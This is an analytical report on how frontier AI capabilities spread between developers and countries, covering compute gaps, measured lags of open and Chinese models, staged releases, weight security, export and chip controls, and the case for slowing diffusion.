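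The poorer developer could invent better algorithms. A shortage of chips encourages this, and a risky idea that fails wastes less money on a small training run than on a huge one. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and experiments already take up most of the compute that AI laboratories buy. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, also save a larger share of compute at larger scales, so they help the richer developer most. The richer developer can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

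A developer that trails the leader could save some research by copying the leader's methods, but the leader can copy in return, especially if the trailing developer publishes its weights and papers. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't replaced most of their research.

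Distillation helps developers who are behind, but even a fourfold saving in compute would only reduce a tenfold disadvantage to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier, but says its evidence is limited and a large breakthrough could change this conclusion.

The main problem with this view is that Chinese developers have kept up better than it implies. Lambert had expected the gap between open and closed models to grow as training became more expensive, but by July 2026 he thought it was shrinking. He and Brand suggest several reasons. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that it helps to be catching up rather than exploring. Chinese developers have far fewer paying users, so they can use more of their chips for research. Their teams are young and concentrate on one model. They also seem to have obtained many more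 chips in the previous six to nine months, including some in other countries.

If the extra chips are the main reason, Epoch AI's argument still holds, because the compute gap was smaller than it looked. Estimates of the gap vary widely. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, while AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discusses a fivefold advantage. Both figures compare national totals, which are divided among many companies, so the gap between two particular developers may differ.

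### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Even if compute is the main obstacle, a given amount of performance needs less of it every year. Pilz and colleagues analyse what this does to the gap between large and small developers. They write a model's performance, p, as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute. The function f_h gives the number of operations this money buys, and f_a gives the performance that the best available algorithms get from those operations. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, and together they can cut costs very quickly. Training a system to label a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

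This progress has two effects. Under the *access effect*, a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. Under the *performance effect*, a fixed budget buys better performance, including for the actor with the largest budget.

Suppose a model becomes able to find serious flaws in web browsers once its performance passes some threshold. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training reaches that threshold first. As training becomes more efficient, a smaller company can build such a model, and eventually an individual can. By then the large company has a much better model, which it might use to find and fix the flaws before the others can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this defence may not work in every field. For instance, a very good biology model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

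The leading developer's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so further spending barely improves accuracy and smaller developers catch up. A leader may still keep its customers because they have built their work around its products. But in law or financial trading, where one side gains by beating the other, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot.

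Large developers have increased their spending much faster than others and keep some of their methods private, and both widen the gap. The basic version of the analysis leaves out these effects because it assumes that everyone's budget stays the same and that everyone learns of new methods at once.

### The price of last year's model

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on the compute for a frontier training run. Each year, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for the same performance by a factor of 3, and cheaper hardware cuts the price of each operation by a factor of 1.3. The cost of matching the model therefore falls by a factor of 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 each year. Meanwhile, the leader uses five times as many operations each year for its newest model. Since operations also get cheaper, its spending grows by a factor of 5 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.8, each year.

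| Years later | Cost of the original performance | The same, if algorithms improve sixfold a year | Leader's spending on its newest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| 1 | $51 million | $26 million | $770 million |
| 2 | $13 million | $3.3 million | $3.0 billion |
| 3 | $3.4 million | $420,000 | $11 billion |

After three years, a well-funded start-up or university group could afford to match the original model. But the leader's newest training run would use 125 times as many operations as its old one, and better algorithms would make each operation 27 times as effective. Its *effective compute*, the product of the two, would have grown 3,375-fold. If algorithms instead improved sixfold a year, even a small company could afford to match the old model, but the leader's effective compute would have grown 27,000-fold. Performance rises slowly with compute,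 so the leader's newest model wouldn't be thousands of times more useful than its old one.

The rates are uncertain. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, or about 1.4-fold a year. The eight-month halving time for language-model algorithms mentioned earlier implies a 2.8-fold annual gain. But researchers measure these gains in different ways, and the gain at one scale may not hold at another.

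The example also assumes that the follower has every improvement the leader has. If secrecy limited the follower to a twofold algorithmic gain each year, matching the model after three years would cost about $11 million instead of $3.4 million. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add to either figure. However, no company can increase its spending nearly fourfold a year for long. At that rate, the leader would spend about $44 billion on a single run in the fourth year. If its spending grew more slowly, others would have a better chance of closing the gap.

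The same assumptions show how long a follower should trail a leader if both keep expanding. When the leader has r times as much compute and everyone's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

lag = ln(r) ÷ ln(g) years

If operations grow fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, g is 15. A tenfold gap in compute then gives a lag of about 10 months. A 16-fold gap gives about 12 months, close to the 13 that, according to 80,000 Hours, researchers would expect for China based on computing power alone.

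### How far behind are they?

The measured lag is shorter. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with the frontier on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which no model was significantly better. The lag behind the frontier averaged four months, compared with three between January 2023 and October 2025.

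To allow for noise, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples of its benchmark results and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

The choice of test affects how far behind Kimi K2.6 appears. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. By the stricter test, Kimi was therefore at least five months behind at release, but the uncertainty in both scores is larger than the difference between them.

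Epoch AI warns that both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers optimize them more for the public ones. The index also omits models that companies have not released.

AISI's measurements cover only cyberattacks. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test doesn't show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

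For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The newer figure of 4 to 7 months suggests that open models have caught up somewhat. But AISI cautioned that they might not soon match the large jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A later joint test with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports that caution. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

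Estimates of the lag for China as a whole are slightly longer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on subjects including cybersecurity, programming and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind. It thinks the gap is widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. 80,000 Hours gives a lag of six and a half months in late 2026.

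This lag is about half what the paper says computing power alone would predict. The paper attributes the difference to distillation, citing an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap and has the same effect as four times as many chips. These figures are consistent with the lag formula, which gives about a year for a 16-fold compute gap and about six months for a fourfold one. But efficient engineering or uncounted chips would also shorten the lag, so this consistency doesn't show that distillation is the cause.

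The lag could also grow to nine months as Chinese developers face export controls and a crackdown on distillation, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

### Why the numbers disagree

These figures depend on which models and tests the researchers chose. Brand, who has published such comparisons, complains that after every open release, one side finds a benchmark that puts the model at the frontier and the other finds one that puts it a year behind.

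Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones also depend on when the lag is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures it on the day each open model is released, when it is shortest. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. If no better open model appears for two months, the lag grows to 5.4 months. Epoch AI's daily average includes this growth between releases.

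These measures are also all backward-looking: they show how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. A government preparing for the spread of a dangerous ability would rather know how long the follower will take to match today's best model. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this requires forecasting compute, talent and the effect of AI on research. The past lag and the time needed to catch up can differ a lot. When GLM-5.2 was released in June, it was nine points behind Claude Fable 5, the best closed model on the same index, and the 3.4-month lag does not show how long closing that gap will take.

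Some reports give the gap as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of about 3%, the lowest on record. Neither figure contradicts a lag of seven months, because a percentage gap depends on where the scale's zero is set. For example, the average gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, or about 5% of the leading score of 159. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same 8 points would be about 14% of the leading score.

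The lag between the release dates of closed and open models can also differ from the lag between when people can use them. Lambert thinks it may take an extra month before people can run and fine-tune a model as large as Kimi K3 at scale, whereas closed developers do this preparation before they announce a model. Brand replies that hosting companies now often receive the weights before release.

### What a constant lag is worth

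Suppose a follower is always six months behind, and the length of task a model can complete doubles every eight months. The leader's model can then handle tasks 1.7 times as long as the follower's. If the length instead doubles every four months, the same six-month lag covers more progress, and the leader's model can handle tasks 2.8 times as long.

The advantage can also shrink while the lag stays the same. If the best models approach a ceiling on some task, a six-month-old model does it almost as well as a new one. This seems to be happening with routine programming. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Many customers would accept a slightly worse model at a much lower price. A software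 company defending itself against a new kind of cyberattack might not, since an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender's model missed.

The length of a lead in months can therefore be the wrong thing to argue about. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Washington has no clear answer to how large a lead over China would be enough. When she asked people there, they implied that a larger lead is always better. Six months might be enough to fix the flaws that one new model can find, but far too little to make hospitals and power companies replace old software.

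### Drafting and leapfrogging

An AI developer can stay just behind the leader and use whatever spreads from it. Cottier calls this *drafting*, after the way racing cyclists save energy by riding close behind someone else. The follower avoids many failed experiments because it can see which approaches worked. It has to stay fairly close, because a developer that is far behind may not understand the leader's latest methods or have the equipment to use them.

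The Moonshot engineer's remark about catching up describes this strategy well. The strategy can also save a lot of money. Lambert imagines a generation of models that costs Anthropic $10 billion to develop and Moonshot only $4 billion. But a drafting developer depends on what the leader releases. If the leader sells its best model to only a few customers and describes it vaguely, the follower has less to learn from. The follower also still needs months to train its own model.

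*Leapfrogging* is using another developer's result to get ahead of that developer. A company might read about a rival's new training method and improve on it before the rival does, because it has better data or more experience in that area. Drafting makes this easier by keeping the follower close enough to pass the leader. But the follower still needs an advance of its own, since copying can at most bring it level.

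Companies with similar resources often overtake each other. On Epoch AI's index, Google and OpenAI each took the lead from the other twice between November 2025 and March 2026, though by margins small enough to be noise. Every model at the index's frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Drafting has kept Chinese developers close for more than three years, but none has taken the lead on this index, as one would expect if compute decides who leads.

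### If AI does more of the research

The leading developers may soon get more help from their own models than other developers get from theirs, a possibility Pilz and colleagues mention in a footnote. A company with better models and more chips could run more automated researchers, which would further improve its algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that such gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and could widen the gap between developers even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

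Under the lag formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by about 10 months when everyone's algorithms improve threefold a year. If automated research raised only the leader's rate, to 4.5-fold, the follower would be nearly 14 months behind after three years. If it raised both rates equally, the lag would settle at about 9 months, because the follower would take less time to make the same progress.

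Which is more likely depends partly on how much of AI's help with research spreads. Chinese developers also say their models speed up their research, and anyone can download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 to write experiment code. New methods that automated researchers discover may spread through papers and job moves, as earlier ones did. But the leaders can use their newest models internally for months before selling them, and may never sell some of them.

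Automated researchers also need chips, both to run on and for testing their ideas. A follower with a perfect copy of the leader's best model but only a tenth of the leader's chips could run about a tenth as many copies.

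## Controls on access and their record

A follower needs a copy of the leader's model to run it. Developers and governments have several ways to keep followers from getting one, and each depends on different people.

| Control | What it covers | Route it closes | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed or partial publication | Anything its maker has not yet released | Open publication, for a while | The maker, and every rival able to publish something similar |
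| Structured access | Weights, and possibly datasets | Open publication, while still allowing use | The provider, its customers and its contractors |
| Security | Weights, code and documents | Theft and leaks | Everyone with access |
| Export law on weights | Unpublished weights of large models | Transfers abroad, including private deals | Developers, cloud companies and other governments |
| Chip controls | No artifact, only the means of training and running one | Replication and incremental research | Chip makers, dealers and data centres in many countries |

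None of these fully stops distillation, because the student's developer needs only the answers that a provider sells.

### Publishing in stages: GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, when a model that could write several coherent paragraphs was still a novelty. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). So it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the training data. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

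OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). But other people could build a model of this size. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated the full version of GPT-2 and planned to release it. A week later Leahy (2019) wrote that he had changed his mind. In an *Addendum* he said that his copy matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse.

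Two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did release their replica in August. OpenGPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and, by their estimate, cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI withheld its full model for nearly nine months, but anyone could download a rough equivalent after about six. When OpenAI published the full model, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

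By then OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse. This could mean the caution worked or the model was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely in hindsight, since the full model has been public ever since without any well-known harm on the scale OpenAI feared. The delay had few downsides, but it is poor evidence of how a staged release would work for a model that could do serious damage.

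Leahy's decision shows how much this kind of control depends on goodwill, since OpenAI had no power over him. Shevlane, who studied the episode for his thesis and interviewed 42 members of the AI research community, concludes that the existing scientific field is an insecure basis for new rules on sharing. Researchers in this field expect to publish their work, so anyone who withholds something is relying on others to withhold it too.

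A staged release can also fail by accident. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so 12 days left little time for it.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release. Testers chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

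### Delaying the paper

A developer can also delay publishing a description of a model. Cottier estimates that OpenAI did this for four months with GPT-3 and DeepMind did it for nine months with Gopher. In his summary for Rethink Priorities, he says both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly, though he did not estimate by how much.

Cottier guessed that others would have found the insights behind GPT-3 within about six months. If so, OpenAI could not have gained much more time than that by waiting longer to publish. He also thought developers should question whether they are in a race to publish, since being first may not be worth the harm of speeding up everyone else.

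He suggested that AI researchers privately discuss these risks with the leading developers, starting with Google. He guessed intuitively that there was a 20% chance (range 1–50%) that such talks would lead the developers to publish one fewer insight per year as important as the 2022 scaling laws. The leading developers have since begun publishing less for commercial reasons, which has achieved much of what the talks were meant to achieve, without any agreement.

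### Structured access

Structured access lets people use an artifact on the owner's terms, usually through an API, without receiving a copy. If someone discovers a new way to misuse a model, the provider can spot it in the queries it records, then add a filter or withdraw the model from everyone the same day. A developer that has published a model's weights can do this only on its own service.

GPT-3 has the longest record of this kind. OpenAI at first made customers apply for access and reviewed what they planned to build. More than six years after the GPT-3 paper, there is no public sign that the weights have leaked. But restricting access did not keep the ability scarce, because within about two years outsiders could download models nearly as good, and they can now download far better ones.

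In 2026, developers restricted access more tightly to models that were very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but offered it only to a group of large technology companies and about forty other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Its successor, Mythos 5, is also open only to selected customers. OpenAI relied more on identity checks. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February, lets security workers who verify their identity use its models for work that the models would otherwise refuse.

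Bloomberg reported in April that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview, a restricted model, without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them had access to Anthropic systems through work for a contractor, and the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of earlier addresses. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Each organisation that a provider gives access to adds employees and contractors whose accounts somebody could misuse.

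By this account, the group used the model but never had its weights, so Anthropic could end the intrusion by cutting off access. It could not have done so if the group had copied the weights.

Cottier proposed extending structured access to datasets, an idea he believed was new. The owner would keep the data on computers it controls, and customers would send in training code and receive a trained model without holding the data themselves. Some medical researchers already work in a similar way through OpenSAFELY, an English service that runs their code on patients' records and returns only the results.

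The idea is harder to apply to language models. A large model may memorise passages and repeat them, so the customer could recover some of the data from the weights. The dataset's owner would also need a data centre big enough for its customers' training runs, or a company it trusted to provide one. Guarding a collection of public web pages would achieve little, because a competitor can gather them again. The proposal makes most sense for data that only one organisation has, such as the records of how a company's engineers solve problems. Cottier himself was not very confident in it.

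### How well developers guard weights

The usual standard for the security of a model's weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building, and defined five security levels. A developer at a given level can probably stop attacks of the corresponding strength.

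| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Rough size of such an operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
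| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The lower levels require ordinary security practices, such as strong passwords and prompt software updates. At the higher levels, a developer has to keep very few copies of the weights, let hardly anyone read them directly, and isolate the machines that hold them. The RAND team thought no developer could yet reach SL5, and getting there would take years and help from national security agencies.

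Developers themselves claim much less than that. Since May 2025 Anthropic has protected its strongest models under a standard it calls ASL-3, which is meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. This is roughly SL3, except that it covers fewer insiders. Google DeepMind recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, and higher levels for those that could automate AI research, but this isn't evidence that the company has reached them. These claims are consistent with the Financial Times report that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could reliably keep out the best state hackers. Outsiders can't easily check any of the claims, and a developer would be unwise to publish its weak points.

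The size of the weights helps the defender. Suppose a data centre limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold a model to 10 megabits per second. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and at that speed they would take

5.6 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁷ ≈ 4.5 million seconds

or 52 days, to leave. A thief who first compressed them to four bits each would still need 13 days, during which somebody might notice. Text answers are tiny by comparison, so a limit like this can leave room for a good deal of ordinary business. Anthropic has included limits on outgoing traffic in its ASL-3 measures.

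Such a limit does not protect an algorithmic idea, which an employee can remember and repeat elsewhere. A company can restrict the weights to a few machines because its researchers rarely need to read the numbers, but they do need to know the methods they are working on. It could keep each team from learning the others' methods, but then a team might spend months on a problem that another had already solved. Secrecy about ideas therefore slows the company's own work, and the loss grows with the number of people it keeps from knowing them.

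### The American rule on weights

In January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration, the US government tried to control model weights by law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, already restricted chip exports. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on weights. It would have required a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 25 times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1. Companies based in the United States and 18 friendly countries could have moved such weights to most of the world without a licence if they met security conditions. The Bureau would normally have refused licences to almost everyone else.

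The Bureau chose a strict policy because it reasoned that once somebody diverted a set of weights, further copying would be difficult to stop. It extended the rule to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, since developers could otherwise avoid the rule by training in another country.

The Bureau exempted published weights because it thought their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model that had reached 10²⁶ operations. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight model, since nobody would have reason to steal it. Any open-weight release that surpassed the previous best, including a Chinese one, could therefore have removed some American models from the rule's coverage.

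The training threshold was a weak point because, as algorithms improved, developers could have trained equally capable models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which the rule would not have covered. The Bureau could have lowered the threshold only by revising the rule. It admitted that better measures of capability might become available.

The rule also put no new restrictions on APIs. Foreign companies could have kept using American models remotely, and developers could have kept collecting those models' outputs to train their own.

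Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and allied countries, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the regulations only eighteen months later, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the rule "has never been enforced".

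The 2026 rule also deleted the export category for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States no longer has an export control written specifically for weights, though sanctions and rules about particular buyers can still apply. The history of the earlier control shows how hard it is to keep one in place through a change of government, but not whether one would work, because the government never enforced it.

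### Open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates how developers make and sell models, but it doesn't try to control who may hold a copy. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. A developer is exempt if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

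The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not they plan to publish it. The largest K2-Horizon model is well below the threshold, at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training by the earlier estimate.

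The European Commission's 2025 guidelines do not count a licence as open-source if some users have to obtain a separate commercial agreement. Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify, because Meta requires such an agreement from larger businesses that sell access to it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers has an exemption much like the American one. Developers do not have to follow the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

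The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until August 2026, so these duties have almost no record yet. The Act lets the Commission have a model withdrawn from the European market. Withdrawing an open-weight model could stop the developer and European companies from offering it, but would not remove the copies other people already have.

### Measures against distillation

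The United States has mostly responded to distillation with accusations and warnings. In April 2026 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told federal agencies that the government would share information with American developers about foreign distillation campaigns and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI advised companies but did not make anything illegal.

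Distillation is hard to control through export law because providers sell their models' answers to millions of people, most of whom use them for ordinary work. The government could ban sales to particular companies, but distillers already use false accounts to hide their identity. It would do better to punish companies it has identified, for instance by cutting them off from American chips or customers. To do this fairly, it would have to prove that a company had distilled a model, which is hard to do in public, as the case of Kimi K3 shows.

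### Why chips are easier to control

Cottier thought that people who want to limit access to advanced AI should focus more on compute than on data or algorithms. He expected compute to remain essential to progress and considered it the easiest of the three to govern.

Chips are easier to control than model weights, mainly because a thief can copy a stolen file of weights for any number of people but can't copy a chip. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100s use about 7 megawatts at full load, before counting cooling, so the local power company will notice the demand.

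Few companies make the chips that developers use to train AI models. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A government with influence over these three companies can affect nearly the whole supply. By contrast, any of the hundreds of people who work with a model's weights might be able to leak them.

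The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to companies headquartered in China that buy chips elsewhere. But under conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026, the government may license some sales to China if shipments of the product there stay below half of those to American customers and the buyer screens remote users.

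### Smuggling and renting

Significant numbers of AI chips have reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

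The largest suspected case concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The suspicion remains unproven, but if it is correct, the case shows that even controls on goods that can be counted, such as chips, require someone to track them after the first sale.

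Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently also take the easier option of renting them in somebody else's data centre and using them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips partly because companies were building data centres there to serve China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau itself had advised that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer.

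On 16 November 2026 the Bureau announced a rule meant to close this gap, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies that report their shipments.

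The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. This is about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform up to about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision usual for training. If 750 of them run at 40% of that speed, together they perform

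750 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

At this rate, pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model would take about 82 days, and training a model that requires 10²⁶ operations would take nearly eleven years. A Chinese company that stays just under the limit could therefore still train a respectable model abroad, but not a frontier one.

It could try to rent 700 chips from each of ten separate operators. The Bureau counts data centres together only if they are networked to work as one. Splitting the chips up this way seriously hampers pre-training, in which chips constantly exchange results. It matters much less for answering customers' queries or generating synthetic data, because each small cluster can work alone. So the rule will probably restrict large training runs more than these other uses.

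The Bureau needs help from many companies outside the United States to enforce the rule. Exporters must find out whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and it counts as a warning sign if the operator can't or won't tell them. Chips already in place can also fall under the rule if the operator starts using them for a restricted customer, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Computing power used only for recommending products or content is exempt.

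WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau has the legal authority for all of this. The Bureau had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The bill passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. The Bureau now also says that its 2023 rule already covered chips exported for a data centre whose main remote user is Chinese, which surprised many companies that had relied on its advice. If a court rules against the Bureau, the gap could reopen.

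It is too early to tell whether the new rule works. Smuggling and rental both got around the earlier controls, but Chinese developers still say they are short of chips. The controls seem to have made computing power more expensive and less certain for them without cutting it off.

### One release is enough

A chip control can fail partially, because each smuggled chip adds only a little to what the buyer can do. If smugglers divert 2% of a year's production, the other 98% still goes where the government intended. But if one of fifty holders of a model's weights publishes its copy, the control on those weights fails entirely, because everybody can then have the model, however well the other forty-nine guard theirs.

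The risk therefore grows with the number of holders and with time. Suppose ten companies hold the same weights, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing them. If these risks are independent, the chance that all ten keep the weights safe for three years is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%

The odds could be better or worse, since the companies may use software with the same flaw or learn from each other's mistakes. Even perfect security would protect only against copying. Gokaslan and Cohen did their work without breaking into OpenAI, and other companies matched GPT-3 without needing its weights.

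All the other controls also stop working once a model is published. A provider can't usefully monitor people who have their own copy, and American and European rules exempt models weaker than a published one because there is no longer anything to protect. Lawmakers can change a bad export rule, and a developer can publish a private model later, but it can't take back one it has published. This is a good reason for developers to wait when they are unsure what a model can do, although waiting also has drawbacks for everyone who would have used it well.

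Controls on files can be useful even if they eventually fail. On some measures, open-weight models have recently matched closed ones after about four to seven months. If that continues, the ten companies need to keep their weights safe for only about half a year, because a leak would add little once someone else has published something similar. The chance that they all succeed for that long is 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

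Whether a few months' delay is worth the trouble depends on whom the control holds back and what others do in the meantime. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview could use the time to repair their software. Attackers who later obtained a similar model would find any flaws left unrepaired as easily as if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on the first day.

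## Whether slowing the spread does good

Cottier's best guess in 2022 was that the spread of AI artifacts did more harm than good by default, but could do good if people chose carefully what to spread. He was mainly worried about *transformative AI*, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. More people were working on making AI powerful than on checking it or making it safe, so he expected the spread of artifacts to speed up powerful AI more than safety work. He held this view tentatively and left most of the question to later research.

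The case for slowing diffusion has five premises:

1. When more actors hold a powerful model, more of them misuse it or take reckless risks with it.
2. Developers with close rivals race, and spend less on safety.
3. Restricting artifacts delays dangerous actors more than it delays the people defending against them.
4. Defenders use the time they gain.
5. The gains are worth more than what society loses in outside scrutiny, competition and widely shared power.

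Someone who worries only about racing between companies does not need the two premises about attackers and defenders. But anyone who wants to restrict artifacts has to show that the benefits outweigh the harms.

### More holders, more harm

Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster with it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 5% with five holders and about 63% with a hundred.

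Spread can do harm even if none of the holders is malicious. If ten developers each judge whether a risky system is safe to switch on, their estimates will differ, and the most optimistic one may go ahead even if the other nine hold back. Cottier also thought that a larger number of powerful actors would have more varied interests, making it harder for them to agree on limits.

The calculation treats all holders alike, which exaggerates the effect of adding ordinary ones. Cottier thought catastrophic misuse would most likely come from a single large actor, such as a government. He found it plausible that tens or even thousands of actors would one day be able to cause a catastrophe, but perhaps only the most malicious of them would try.

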